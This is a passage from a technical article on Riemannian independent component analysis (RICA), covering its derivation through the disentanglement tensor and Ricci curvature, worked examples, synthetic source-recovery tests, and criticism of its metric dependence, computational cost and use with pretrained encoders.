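which is the same at a given data point in every coordinate system. Cunningham calls it the Hausdorff density.

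In the earlier example, a square's side length $\ell$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so its area $a = \ell^2$ has density $1/(2\sqrt a)$. If we measure the distance between two squares by the difference in their side lengths, then since $d\ell = da/(2\sqrt a)$, the metric in the area coordinate is $g = 1/(4a)$, and $\sqrt g = 1/(2\sqrt a)$. The density relative to volume is therefore 1, whether we describe the squares by side length or by area.

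A density that is uniform relative to one metric's volume usually isn't uniform relative to another's. Pennec notes that using a metric to define volume only replaces the choice of volume with the choice of metric.

### The covariant Hessian

Ordinary second derivatives also depend on the coordinates. The covariant Hessian $\nabla^2\psi$ of a function $\psi$ removes this dependence by measuring how $\psi$ curves along geodesics. In any coordinates, its entries are

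$$(\nabla^2\psi)_{ij} = \partial_i\partial_j\psi - \sum_k \Gamma^k_{ij}\,\partial_k\psi.$$

The Christoffel symbols $\Gamma^k_{ij}$ are combinations of the metric's first derivatives, and they correct for the way the metric changes along the coordinate lines.

In the same example, let the function be the side length, which is $\psi = \sqrt a$ in the area coordinate. Its ordinary second derivative is $-\tfrac14 a^{-3/2}$. The only Christoffel symbol is $-1/(2a)$, so the correction term is also $-\tfrac14 a^{-3/2}$. Subtracting it gives a covariant Hessian of zero, as expected, because the metric measures distance by side length, so $\psi$ increases at a constant rate along a geodesic.

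The Christoffel symbols are zero at the origin of normal coordinates, so the covariant Hessian of $\log\rho$ equals its ordinary Hessian there. This is the first part of the Hessian we need.

### Ricci curvature and the disentanglement tensor

The second part comes from the volume factor $\sqrt{\det g_s}$. On a positively curved space, geodesics that leave $x_0$ in slightly different directions spread apart more slowly than in flat space, so a small region has less volume than its image on the flat map.

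Ricci curvature, written $\mathrm{Ric}$, measures this effect in each direction. In an $n$-dimensional space, its value for a direction $u$ of length 1 is $n-1$ times the average curvature of the planes that contain $u$. It is zero in flat space and equals $(n-1)g$ on an $n$-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The lecture notes *Riemann Curvature, Ricci, and Scalar Curvature in Geodesic Coordinates* give the expansion

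$$\sqrt{\det g_s(s)} = 1 - \tfrac16\, s^\top \mathrm{Ric}\; s + \dots,$$

where the omitted terms are of third order or higher. To second order, the logarithm of this factor is $-\tfrac16 s^\top \mathrm{Ric}\,s$, whose Hessian is $-\tfrac13\mathrm{Ric}$. Adding the two parts gives

$$\mathcal D = \nabla^2\log\rho - \tfrac13\,\mathrm{Ric}.$$

Cunningham calls $\mathcal D$ the disentanglement tensor. In normal coordinates, its matrix at the base point is exactly the Hessian of the log density.

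### Where the one third comes from

The factor of one third is a general fact about normal coordinates and has nothing to do with the data. The simplest case is a surface with constant curvature $K$. Consider two geodesics that leave $x_0$ at a small angle $\theta$. At distance $r$, the gap between them is $\theta\, w(r)$, where

$$w'' = -Kw, \qquad w(0) = 0, \qquad w'(0) = 1.$$

In flat space, $w = r$. With curvature, $w \approx r - Kr^3/6$, where the 6 appears because differentiating $r^3$ twice gives $6r$. In normal coordinates, the two geodesics are straight lines with a gap of $\theta r$, so the true area of a small patch is about $w/r \approx 1 - Kr^2/6$ times its area in those coordinates. Since $r^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2$, the second derivative of this ratio with respect to either coordinate is about $-K/3$.

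*Riemann Normal Coordinates, Smooth Lattices and Numerical Relativity* gives an algebraic argument for any number of dimensions. Because every straight line through the origin is a geodesic, certain groups of three derivatives of the Christoffel symbols must sum to zero. If we call them $a$, $b$ and $c$, then $a + b + c = 0$. The curvature determines the differences $a-b$ and $a-c$, so

$$a = \tfrac13\big[(a-b) + (a-c)\big].$$

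This puts a factor of one third into the second-order expansion of the metric. Taking the square root of the determinant halves that factor, and taking the second derivative doubles it back to one third.

Pennec found the same correction when extending the Gaussian distribution to manifolds. This distribution has a density relative to volume proportional to $e^{-s^\top P s/2}$ in normal coordinates around its mean. In flat space, $P$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. On a curved space, a tightly concentrated distribution has

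$$P \approx \Sigma^{-1} - \tfrac13\,\mathrm{Ric}.$$

At the mean, $\nabla^2\log\rho = -P$ and the two curvature corrections cancel, so $\mathcal D \approx -\Sigma^{-1}$. For such data, RICA at the mean returns approximately the directions PCA would find in the tangent plane. According to Cunningham, RICA's closest geometric relatives are extensions of PCA to manifolds. Those methods choose directions by variance or by how well they reconstruct the data, while RICA uses second derivatives of the log density.

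### The algorithm

We can calculate $\mathcal D$ in the original data coordinates without first constructing normal coordinates. Let $u = \log p_x - \tfrac13\log\det g$. Cunningham's formula is

$$\mathcal D_{ij} = \partial_i\partial_j u - \sum_k \Gamma^k_{ij}\,\partial_k u - \tfrac13\sum_a \partial_a\Gamma^a_{ij} + \tfrac13\sum_{a,b}\Gamma^a_{ib}\Gamma^b_{aj}.$$

The first two terms are the covariant Hessian of $u$. The density relative to volume contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det g$, and part of the Ricci term cancels a sixth, leaving one third.

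The algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose a data point $x_0$ and compute the matrices $g$ and $\mathcal D$ there.
2. Solve the generalized eigenvalue problem $\mathcal D v = \lambda\, g v$. Scale each of the $n$ solutions so that $v^\top g v = 1$, choose them to be perpendicular under the metric, and make them the columns of $J$.
3. For each nearby data point $x$, compute $s = J^{-1}\log_{x_0}(x)$.

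Step 2 gives a matrix $J$ with $J^\top g J = I$ and $J^\top \mathcal D J = \Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The first equation makes the axes valid for normal coordinates. The second makes the Hessian of the log density diagonal in those coordinates, so they satisfy pointwise disentanglement. Such a $J$ always exists because $\mathcal D$ is symmetric and $g$ is positive definite.

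Cunningham's Python package *local_coordinates*, available on PyPI, uses automatic differentiation to compute the geometric quantities. It handles pullback metrics, curvature tensors, and the exponential and logarithmic maps.

### When the answer is unique

If all $n$ eigenvalues are different, the axes are unique up to order and sign, and so are the coordinates of every point near $x_0$. The metric determines the unit of each coordinate. If two eigenvalues are equal, the method determines only the plane that their eigenvectors span, and any rotation within that plane is equally valid.

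The answer also doesn't depend on the coordinates that describe the data. Suppose we replace $x$ with $z$, where $x = \phi(z)$, and let $\Phi$ be the derivative matrix of $\phi$ at the base point. Then $g$ becomes $\Phi^\top g\,\Phi$ and $\mathcal D$ becomes $\Phi^\top\mathcal D\,\Phi$. The eigenvalues are unchanged, and the new eigenvectors represent the same directions. This holds only if we convert the metric along with the data. If we use the Euclidean metric both before and after a nonlinear change of coordinates, we are using two different metrics and may get two different answers.

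This theorem guarantees a unique result for a given density and metric, but matching the true sources requires further assumptions. Suppose the sources are independent, with smooth densities, and changing each one moves the data point along a geodesic from $x_0$, so that $x = \exp_{x_0}(As)$, where $s$ contains the sources and the columns of $A$ are orthonormal under the metric. Then $\mathcal D$ is diagonal in the source coordinates, and RICA recovers the sources if the eigenvalues are distinct.

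### Linear ICA as a special case

Consider linear ICA with $x = As$ and independent sources of variance 1, and let the metric be the inverse covariance matrix, $g = C^{-1}$. This metric is the same everywhere, so the space is flat and geodesics are straight lines. The Christoffel symbols and the Ricci curvature are zero, and $\mathcal D$ is simply the Hessian of the log density. With $W = A^{-1}$,

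$$\mathcal D = W^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(d_1,\dots,d_n)\,W, \qquad g = (AA^\top)^{-1} = W^\top W,$$

where $d_i = (\log p_i)''(s_i)$, evaluated at the base point. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th column of $A$, then $Wa_i = e_i$, and therefore

$$\mathcal D a_i = d_i W^\top e_i = d_i\, g a_i .$$

The columns of $A$ are the eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues are the second derivatives $d_i$. The columns already have length 1 under the metric. Since the logarithmic map in flat space is $x - x_0$, step 3 returns the sources minus their values at the base point.

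The metric takes the place of the second data point in the two-point method for linear ICA. The matrix $-C^{-1}$ is also the Hessian, at every point, of the log density of a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. RICA with this metric therefore compares the curvature of the data's log density with that of this Gaussian, and an eigenvalue of $-1$ means that the two curvatures are equal along the corresponding eigenvector.

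For a numerical case, use the earlier mixing matrix with columns $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$. Let the first source be Gaussian and the second logistic, which is a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails. With variance 1, their second derivatives are

$$d_{\text{Gaussian}} = -1, \qquad d_{\text{logistic}}(s) = -\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{1}{\cosh^2\!\big(\pi s/(2\sqrt3)\big)}.$$

At the origin, the logistic value is about $-1.64$. The two matrices are

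$$\mathcal D \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.474 & 0.599 \\ 0.599 & -0.974 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -7 \\ -7 & 13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(2,2)$ satisfies $\mathcal D v = -g v$, and $(3,1)$ satisfies $\mathcal D v = -1.64\,g v$. RICA therefore recovers both columns of the mixing matrix from a single point.

The table shows how the result depends on the sources and the base point.

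| Sources | Source values at the base point | Eigenvalues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian and logistic | (0, 0) | −1 and −1.64 | Separated |
| Two Gaussian | Any | −1 and −1 | Any rotation fits |
| Two logistic | (0, 0) | −1.64 and −1.64 | Any rotation fits |
| Two logistic | (0, 1) | −1.64 and −0.79 | Separated |

The two Gaussian sources tie everywhere, as expected from Comon's theorem. Two logistic sources tie at base points where $s_1 = s_2$ or $s_1 = -s_2$, but almost any other data point separates them. Comon's theorem uses the whole distribution and has no such exceptions. It also covers uniform sources, which neither the two-point method nor RICA with this metric can separate.

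If we use the Euclidean metric, $g = I$, for the same kind of data, the eigenvectors must be perpendicular in the ordinary sense, so they can't be the columns $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$. If both sources are Gaussian, $\mathcal D = -C^{-1}$ everywhere, and its eigenvectors are the principal axes from PCA. They lie at about 30 and 120 degrees from the horizontal, with eigenvalues of $-0.06$ and $-1.07$. Because these eigenvalues are distinct, RICA returns unique directions even though the sources can't be recovered. With the inverse covariance as the metric, the eigenvalues for the same data are equal, so the directions are not unique.

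### The uniform sphere

Suppose the data are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The density relative to volume is $\rho = 1/(4\pi)$ everywhere, so the covariant Hessian of its logarithm is zero. The Ricci curvature of this two-dimensional surface equals $g$, which gives

$$\mathcal D = -\tfrac13\, g .$$

The Hessian of the log density is $-\tfrac13 I$ in every choice of normal coordinates, so every choice satisfies pointwise disentanglement and RICA has no preferred directions at any point. This is correct, because a uniformly covered sphere looks the same in every direction.

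None of these coordinates are independent, however. With $r = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, their density is

$$p_s(s) = \frac{1}{4\pi}\,\frac{\sin r}{r}, \qquad r < \pi .$$

The factor $\sin r/r$ is the ratio of a circle's true length on the sphere to its length on the flat map, which is 0.64 at the equator. Its logarithm is

$$\log\frac{\sin r}{r} = -\frac{r^2}{6} - \frac{r^4}{180} - \dots$$

The first term is $-\tfrac16 s_1^2 - \tfrac16 s_2^2$, which has no cross term between the two coordinates. The second contains $r^4 = s_1^4 + 2s_1^2s_2^2 + s_2^4$, so it contributes the cross term $-s_1^2s_2^2/90$. The log density of independent coordinates has no cross terms. This cross term is fourth order, so it doesn't affect the second derivatives at the origin.

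Relative to its value at the origin, the density is 0.841 at $(1,0)$ and at $(0,1)$. If the coordinates were independent, it would be $0.841^2 = 0.708$ at $(1,1)$, but it is 0.698. The dependence is slight even at a distance of 1, or 57 degrees, from the base point. It becomes much stronger near the edge of the map. For example, if $s_1 = 3$, $s_2$ must lie between about $-0.93$ and $0.93$. Rotating the axes leaves the density unchanged, so it can't remove the dependence.

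### Curvature that selects directions

The Ricci curvature of a surface is a multiple of $g$. Subtracting a third of it shifts both eigenvalues by the same amount, so in two dimensions the correction can't change which directions RICA selects. The metric can still affect those directions through the covariant Hessian of $\log\rho$, as the white square shows.

The pixel-based metric for slightly blurred pictures of the square gave a small step the squared length $4r\,dp^2 + 8r\,dr^2$, up to a constant that we can set to 1. Here $p$ is again the centre's position and $r$ the half-side. Suppose position and half-side are independent and uniform. Since $\sqrt{\det g}$ is proportional to $r$, the density relative to volume is proportional to $1/r$. Cunningham's formula then gives

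$$\mathcal D = \begin{pmatrix} -\dfrac{1}{3r^2} & 0 \\ 0 & \dfrac{4}{3r^2}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 4r & 0 \\ 0 & 8r \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $-1/(12r^3)$ for position and $1/(6r^3)$ for size. For a half-side of 0.2, they are about $-10.4$ and $20.8$. The two eigenvalues are never equal, so RICA always selects position and size as its directions.

This agrees with the true sources, but the agreement comes from the metric. Suppose the pictures had instead been generated by sampling the positions of the left and right edges independently from uniform distributions whose ranges don't overlap. The density would again be constant in $p$ and $r$, and RICA would still select position and size, even though the true sources would be the edges.

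The geodesics also separate position from size only near the base point. The geodesic in the direction of size just enlarges or shrinks the square. The one that starts in the direction of position follows the parabola

$$r = r_0 + \frac{(p-p_0)^2}{8r_0},$$

where $p_0$ and $r_0$ describe the square at the base point. Starting from a half-side of 0.2, a shift of 0.2 therefore enlarges the half-side to 0.225. The reason is that moving a small square changes fewer pixels. The shortest path between two distant squares of equal size shrinks the square on the way and then enlarges it again, and only at the midpoint does position change alone.

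In three or more dimensions, Ricci curvature alone can distinguish directions. Suppose each data point consists of a location on a sphere of radius 1 and a position on a line, with constant density relative to volume. The Ricci curvature is 1 in the two directions along the sphere and 0 along the line, so the eigenvalues of $\mathcal D$ are $-\tfrac13$, $-\tfrac13$ and 0. RICA separates the line from the sphere, but it can't determine axes on the sphere. If a second sphere of the same size replaces the line, all four eigenvalues are $-\tfrac13$, and RICA can't separate the two spheres, although parallel transport can.

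## Tests, limits and criticism of the Riemannian method, 2026

Cunningham tested Riemannian ICA (RICA) on synthetic data with known sources and geometry. The test did not include pretrained encoders, which are the method's main motivation.

### The source-recovery experiment

The data lay on four kinds of manifold: a sphere; hyperbolic space, where geodesics spread apart faster than in flat space; a flat torus, where every coordinate is an angle that wraps around; and the space of symmetric positive-definite matrices, such as covariance matrices. The first three had 32 dimensions, and the matrices were 8 by 8, with 36 distinct entries. Cunningham then repeated the test with about 64 dimensions.

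Each data point came from the geodesic model of the previous section, $x = \exp_{x_0}(Js)$, with randomly chosen axes as the columns of $J$. The sources were independent and followed logistic distributions. The first had scale 0.3, and each later scale was 0.85 times the previous one. A typical sample was a distance of about 1 from the base point. Each run used 10,000 samples, and the scores are averages over five random seeds and five choices of $J$.

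The baselines were FastICA and a conformal version of nonlinear ICA. The conformal model was a chain of eight Möbius transformations, the only conformal maps that Liouville's theorem allows here. Both baselines received the data in two coordinate systems per manifold. RICA's mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 1.00 in every case, and the table gives the baselines' scores.

| Manifold | Coordinates | FastICA, about 32 | FastICA, about 64 | Conformal, about 32 | Conformal, about 64 |
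|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Surrounding space | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Sphere | Stereographic map | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Hyperbolic space | Surrounding space | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hyperbolic space | Poincaré ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Flat torus | Angles | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Flat torus | Sines and cosines | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Matrices | Matrix logarithm | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
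| Matrices | Matrix entries | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

FastICA usually did well because most samples were close enough to the base point for the mixing to be nearly linear. Its best scores came from the torus angles and the matrix logarithm. These are normal coordinates at the base point, up to a rotation, so the data expressed in them are a linear mixture of the sources.

The conformal model's poor scores are weak evidence against conformal ICA. Cunningham attributes them to the model's training. The source scales span two orders of magnitude in 32 dimensions and four in 64. Maximum likelihood then recovers the large sources and loses the small ones, whereas FastICA starts by whitening, which puts all directions on the same scale. The scores for torus angles and matrix logarithms support this explanation. In those coordinates the true mixing is a rotation, which is conformal, yet the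 model reached only 0.89 and 0.85. On the sphere and in hyperbolic space, the exponential map isn't conformal, so even perfect training would not have given the model the right mixing function.

### Why the perfect scores say little

RICA had the true metric, the right base point and the exact density. FastICA had only the samples, and the conformal model had the samples and the true source scales. The data also followed the geodesic model under which RICA is guaranteed to recover the sources.

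The calculation was more favourable still. To save time, Cunningham computed the disentanglement tensor $\mathcal D$ from the known source density and the true matrix $J$:

$$\mathcal D = J^{-\top}\,\Lambda\,J^{-1},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal Hessian of the sources' log density at the origin. Diagonalizing this matrix returns the columns of $J$ by construction. Cunningham checked that the shortcut agrees with the full formula wherever both were practical to compute. The perfect scores therefore confirm the algebra and the code, but they don't measure how well RICA would work with an estimated density.

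In theory, the choice of coordinate system doesn't affect RICA's result, so Cunningham ran it in only one of the two. This is why its scores are the same in both.

Ordinary PCA, applied after the logarithmic map, would probably have matched RICA. The map turns these data into a linear mixture of uncorrelated sources with different variances along perpendicular axes, and PCA can find such axes without the density. With 10,000 samples, its MCC should be above 0.99. FastICA scored 0.99 in coordinates that were already normal, which also suggests that RICA's accuracy here comes mostly from the logarithmic map. Sources with equal variances, or correlated directions that PCA would choose wrongly, would test the tensor better.

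The experiment barely tests the curvature correction either. On the 32-dimensional sphere, the Ricci curvature is $31g$, so the correction lowers every eigenvalue by $31/3$. In hyperbolic space it raises them all by the same amount, and on the flat torus it is zero. The axes stay the same in all three cases because the correction shifts every eigenvalue equally. For the 8 by 8 matrices, the Ricci curvature is zero in the direction that scales the whole matrix and $-2g$ in all perpendicular directions, so the correction can change the axes. But its effect is small because the gaps between the sources' own eigenvalues are much larger than the correction. Leaving it out would typically tilt the most affected axes by about half a degree, and the MCC would still round to 1.00.

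### Distant samples and tied eigenvalues

Cunningham also looked for settings where RICA fails. One test raised the scale of the first source from 0.05 to 2, which moved the samples further from the base point. Recovery failed once samples passed the injectivity radius. On the sphere, for example, a source value of 4 with all others at zero carries the data point past the opposite pole, which is at distance $\pi$. The shortest route back has length $2\pi - 4$, so the logarithmic map returns about $-2.28$ instead of 4. Hyperbolic space and the positive-definite matrices have an infinite injectivity radius, so this problem can't occur there in exact arithmetic.

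Another test made the source scales more alike, which brings the eigenvalues closer together. When neighbouring scales differ by only 0.1%, the first two eigenvalues are about $-5.56$ and $-5.57$. RICA stayed accurate down to a small gap and then failed, while FastICA deteriorated sooner. On the sphere, nearly equal scales also move the samples outwards, so that about a third of them lie beyond the injectivity radius.

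With an estimated tensor, RICA would probably fail at much larger eigenvalue gaps. In the main experiment, the first two eigenvalues differ by about 2.1, so an error of 0.5 in the off-diagonal entry between them would rotate the corresponding axes by about 13 degrees.

### A condition that every data set meets

The main conceptual objection is that RICA can achieve pointwise disentanglement even when the data have no independent factors. Pointwise disentanglement requires the Hessian of the log density to be diagonal at the base point. The Hessian is symmetric, and every symmetric matrix is diagonal in some set of perpendicular axes, so RICA can meet this condition for any smooth density and metric. On the uniform sphere, every choice of axes meets it, although none gives independent coordinates.

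Cunningham presents the condition only as necessary for independence, which fairly describes the theorem. An analyst can use the condition to rule out a particular set of axes, but not to determine whether any axes at that point correspond to independent factors.

Cunningham estimated the total correlation of the recovered coordinates, a form of mutual information that is zero only if they are independent. RICA's estimates were between $-0.01$ and 0.02, while FastICA's reached 4.09 for matrix entries in the smaller test. An analyst could apply this measure to real data near a base point, because it doesn't require the true sources. But it is hard to estimate in many dimensions. One FastICA estimate was $-0.18$, although the true value can't be negative.

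### Which metric to use

RICA's axes depend on the metric as much as on the data. Cunningham replies that the method takes the geometry as an input and can use metrics from many other methods. This makes RICA flexible, but leaves the most important choice, the metric, to the analyst.

The accuracy of GEOMANCER, the method that separates factors by parallel transport, can depend heavily on how the latent vectors are represented. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* tested it on a three-dimensional model of a rabbit with varying pose and lighting. With the true latent vectors as input, the recovered directions were off by an average of 0.024 radians, or 1.4 degrees. Rotating the vectors made no difference, but applying a random linear map raised the error to 1.42 radians, no better than the 1.26 expected by chance.

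A trained network's activations have the same ambiguity. Two networks with identical predictions can have last-layer activations that differ by an invertible linear map, $h' = Bh$. If $J_h$ is the derivative matrix of $h$, their pullback metrics are

$$g = J_h^\top J_h, \qquad g' = J_h^\top B^\top B\, J_h .$$

These are equal if $B$ is a rotation, since then $B^\top B = I$, but generally not otherwise. For example, suppose the activations are simply the two data coordinates, and

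$$\mathcal D = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

RICA then returns axes at 45 and 135 degrees. Doubling the first activation and halving the output weights applied to it leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes the metric to $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and moves the axes to about 31 and 99 degrees.

Whitening the activations first removes this dependence. If $C$ is their covariance matrix, whitening changes the pullback metric to $J_h^\top C^{-1} J_h$. For the second network the covariance is $BCB^\top$, and the two copies of $B$ cancel:

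$$J_h^\top B^\top (BCB^\top)^{-1} B J_h = J_h^\top C^{-1} J_h .$$

Whitening therefore makes the metric agree between the two networks, but the metric may still be wrong, and whitening can't remove any nonlinear differences between the networks' earlier layers.

Blending with the Euclidean metric adds another choice, the weight of each metric. An image with 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an encoder with 768 activations gives length zero to at least 149,760 independent directions at each image. In those directions, the blended metric is only a multiple of the Euclidean one. The weight can also rotate the axes. For the earlier encoder whose only activation is $x_1 + x_2$, with $\mathcal D = \mathrm{diag}(-1, -2)$, the first axis is horizontal under the Euclidean metric, at 20 degrees with an equal blend, and at 26 degrees when the encoder has 90% of the weight.

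### From local axes to a concept

A concept such as "size" should mean the same thing for different pictures, but RICA finds separate axes at each base point. Matching the axes across points by the order of their eigenvalues is unreliable. For example, with two logistic sources of equal variance, the eigenvalue nearer zero belongs to whichever source is further from its mean, so the order changes between data points.

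Matching axes by direction works better but can also fail. Suppose the metric is Euclidean and the log density near some point is

$$\text{constant} - (x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \tfrac16\,(x_1^3 - 3x_1x_2^2).$$

Its Hessian is

$$-2I + \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & -x_2 \\ -x_2 & -x_1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the eigenvalues are tied at the origin and distinct everywhere else. If we follow one axis around a small circle about the origin, it turns by exactly half a turn. An arrow along it comes back pointing the other way, so we can't consistently define which direction means "more".

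Cunningham accepts that RICA doesn't give a global interpretation of features, and suggests that later research could build one that agrees with RICA at each point. For a product of curved spaces, GEOMANCER already joins local directions into global factors. For ordinary data, it is still unclear when RICA's axes could be joined in this way.

### Assumptions compared

The table sets the assumptions of linear ICA beside those of RICA.

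| | Linear ICA | RICA |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | One matrix mixes the sources for every data point | No model of the origin; a metric on the data space |
| Independence | Sources are independent | Not needed to run the method |
| Distribution | At most one Gaussian source | All eigenvalues at the base point are distinct |
| Density | Unknown, and need not be smooth | Known, with second derivatives |
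| Geometry | Whitening, estimated from the data | A positive-definite metric with second derivatives |
| Where the result applies | All the data | Near the base point, within the injectivity radius |
| Remaining ambiguity | Order, sign and scale | Order and sign; the metric fixes the scale |
| Needed to match true sources | The assumptions above | Independent sources that act along geodesics from the base point |

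RICA does without a global mixing function, but an analyst who wants to recover the true sources must again assume independence and model how the sources act. That model needs to hold only near one point, which is an advantage for variables such as hue or angle that no single straight axis can represent.

RICA also places a different kind of condition on the source distributions than linear ICA does. Linear ICA cannot recover Gaussian sources, whatever their variances. If Cunningham had used Gaussian sources with different variances, RICA would still have scored 1.00, because the true metric would have determined which directions were perpendicular before mixing. The metric provides the information that linear ICA gets from non-Gaussianity.

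Linear ICA needs less independence than the table suggests. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proved that the sources need only be pairwise mean independent, which means that knowing one source doesn't change the average of another. Any weaker condition of this kind leaves the sources ambiguous. In simulations, requiring full independence sometimes made the estimates worse.

### The cost of curvature

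Cunningham says RICA requires a prohibitive amount of computation for typical pretrained models. The pullback metric contains first derivatives of the encoder, and $\mathcal D$ contains second derivatives of the metric, so the calculation needs third derivatives of the encoder. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, which gives about 14.5 billion distinct Christoffel symbols. An efficient program wouldn't store them all, but it would still have to compute the sums that contain them.

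The metric alone already takes a lot of computation. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) found that computing pullback metrics scales poorly with network size, and replaced exact derivatives with finite differences, which need only two evaluations of the network per direction. Finite differences are less suitable for third derivatives because they then divide by the cube of the step size. With a step of 0.01, a rounding error of one ten-millionth becomes an error of about 0.1.

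Estimating curvature from samples is no easier. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) derived an error proportional to $n^{-2/d}$ for a grid of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. Halving the error requires twice as many points in two dimensions, but 65,536 times as many in 32. RICA at least avoids the full curvature tensor. *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) uses Ricci curvature as a practical diagnostic for learned geometries because it has only $d^2$ entries.

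RICA is also harder to apply to language models, because text consists of separate tokens and a function cannot be differentiated with respect to them. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) instead used the 768 numbers with which the language model BERT represents each token. It computed a pullback metric for these representations through a second, specially trained encoder, and added a small term to keep the metric positive definite. Such a metric can therefore be computed, but it measures what the second encoder responds to, and RICA would also need a density for the representations.

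### Reading a density from an encoder

A pretrained encoder might also supply the density. In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These encoders learn to make the representation of one altered view of an image predictable from that of another, while a second training term keeps different images from having the same representation.

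Many JEPAs push their representations towards a round Gaussian distribution, which in high dimensions is nearly uniform on a sphere. To spread the data evenly, the encoder has to stretch crowded regions more than sparse ones, so the amount of stretching reveals the density. In one dimension, a function that makes the data uniform between 0 and 1 has a slope equal to the density. Balestriero and colleagues' general estimate, JEPA-SCORE, is

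$$\sum_k \log \sigma_k(J_h(x)),$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the nonzero singular values of $J_h$, the factors by which the encoder stretches small steps in perpendicular directions.

On data from a mixture of Gaussians, this score's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the dimension and the number of samples. The true density of real images is unknown, so Balestriero and colleagues inspected the rankings from encoders such as DINOv2 and MetaCLIP. Flying birds scored higher than seated ones, and pictures of galaxies scored lower than the photographs in ImageNet. The estimate is exact only at the optimum of training. Even then, if several inputs have the same representation, the estimated density can be too high for some and too low for others. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) later used the score to generate unusual images, and noted that calculating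 it exactly often takes too much computation.

RICA needs accurate second derivatives of the log density, and a good correlation doesn't guarantee them. Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(20x)$ to a log density hardly changes its values but changes its second derivative by up to 4, while the second derivative of a standard Gaussian's log density is $-1$.

In real data, the eigenvalues may also be close together in the directions of greatest interest. *Trajectory Planning without Trajectory Data* (2026) assumes that data lie near a curved surface, with some noise. The log density is almost flat along the surface and falls steeply away from it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the eigenvalue across the surface is about $-10{,}000$ under the Euclidean metric. Along the surface, Gaussian factors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 have eigenvalues of $-1$ and $-0.25$. A small relative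 error in the Hessian could be larger than the difference between these two eigenvalues.

Taking both the density and the metric from the same JEPA causes a more basic problem. If the encoder is invertible and has as many activations as the data have coordinates, the product of its Jacobian's singular values is $\sqrt{\det g}$. JEPA-SCORE then gives a density proportional to $\sqrt{\det g}$, which is constant relative to the metric's volume. The encoder's pullback metric is also flat, so $\mathcal D = 0$ and every choice of axes fits equally well.

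Using the exact density wouldn't help if training had fully succeeded. If the activations are exactly Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then $\mathcal D = -g/\sigma^2$ and all eigenvalues are again equal, which is the same ambiguity that Gaussian sources cause in ICA. A real encoder doesn't match the Gaussian target exactly and usually has fewer activations than inputs, so RICA would return some axes, but they would partly reflect imperfect training and the Euclidean part of the blended metric.

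The problem matters because there are theoretical reasons to make representations Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that LeJEPA, an encoder with an explicit Gaussian target, recovers latent variables up to a linear map in a broad class of settings. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) points out that only Gaussian latents have this guarantee in that Euclidean framework. It extends the theory to latents on spheres and tori, and concludes that the target distribution should match the geometry of the latents. An encoder with a non-Gaussian target might give RICA more structure to use, but a uniform distribution on a sphere would again produce ties.

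### Faster normal coordinates

By early December 2026, no application of RICA to a pretrained encoder appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, Cunningham's *Learning Normal Coordinates on Riemannian Manifolds with Flow Charts* (2026), speeds up one step of RICA by training invertible neural networks, called flow charts, to approximate normal coordinates around any chosen base point.

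The training uses a property that defines normal coordinates. If $z$ are coordinates centred on the base point and $g_z$ is the metric written in them, they are normal exactly when

$$g_z(z)\,z = z$$

at every point of a suitable region. The network can check this equation without computing a single geodesic. Once it holds, the exponential and logarithmic maps need only one pass through the network and a multiplication by a matrix.

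Cunningham tested flow charts on 16 geometries with up to 30 dimensions. Twelve had exact formulas and four were built from data. After training, the charts computed logarithmic maps a median of 60 and 72 times faster than two numerical methods of similar accuracy. They computed exponential maps 1.4 to 8.2 times faster in the high-dimensional cases, but more slowly on two-dimensional point clouds.

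An accurate flow chart could also simplify the tensor calculation, because $\mathcal D$ is the ordinary Hessian of the log density in normal coordinates. But training doesn't directly control the derivatives this calculation would need, and the density would still have to come from another source. Cunningham also reports difficulty extending flow charts to images, possibly because the distances between neighbouring data points vary so much from one base point to another.
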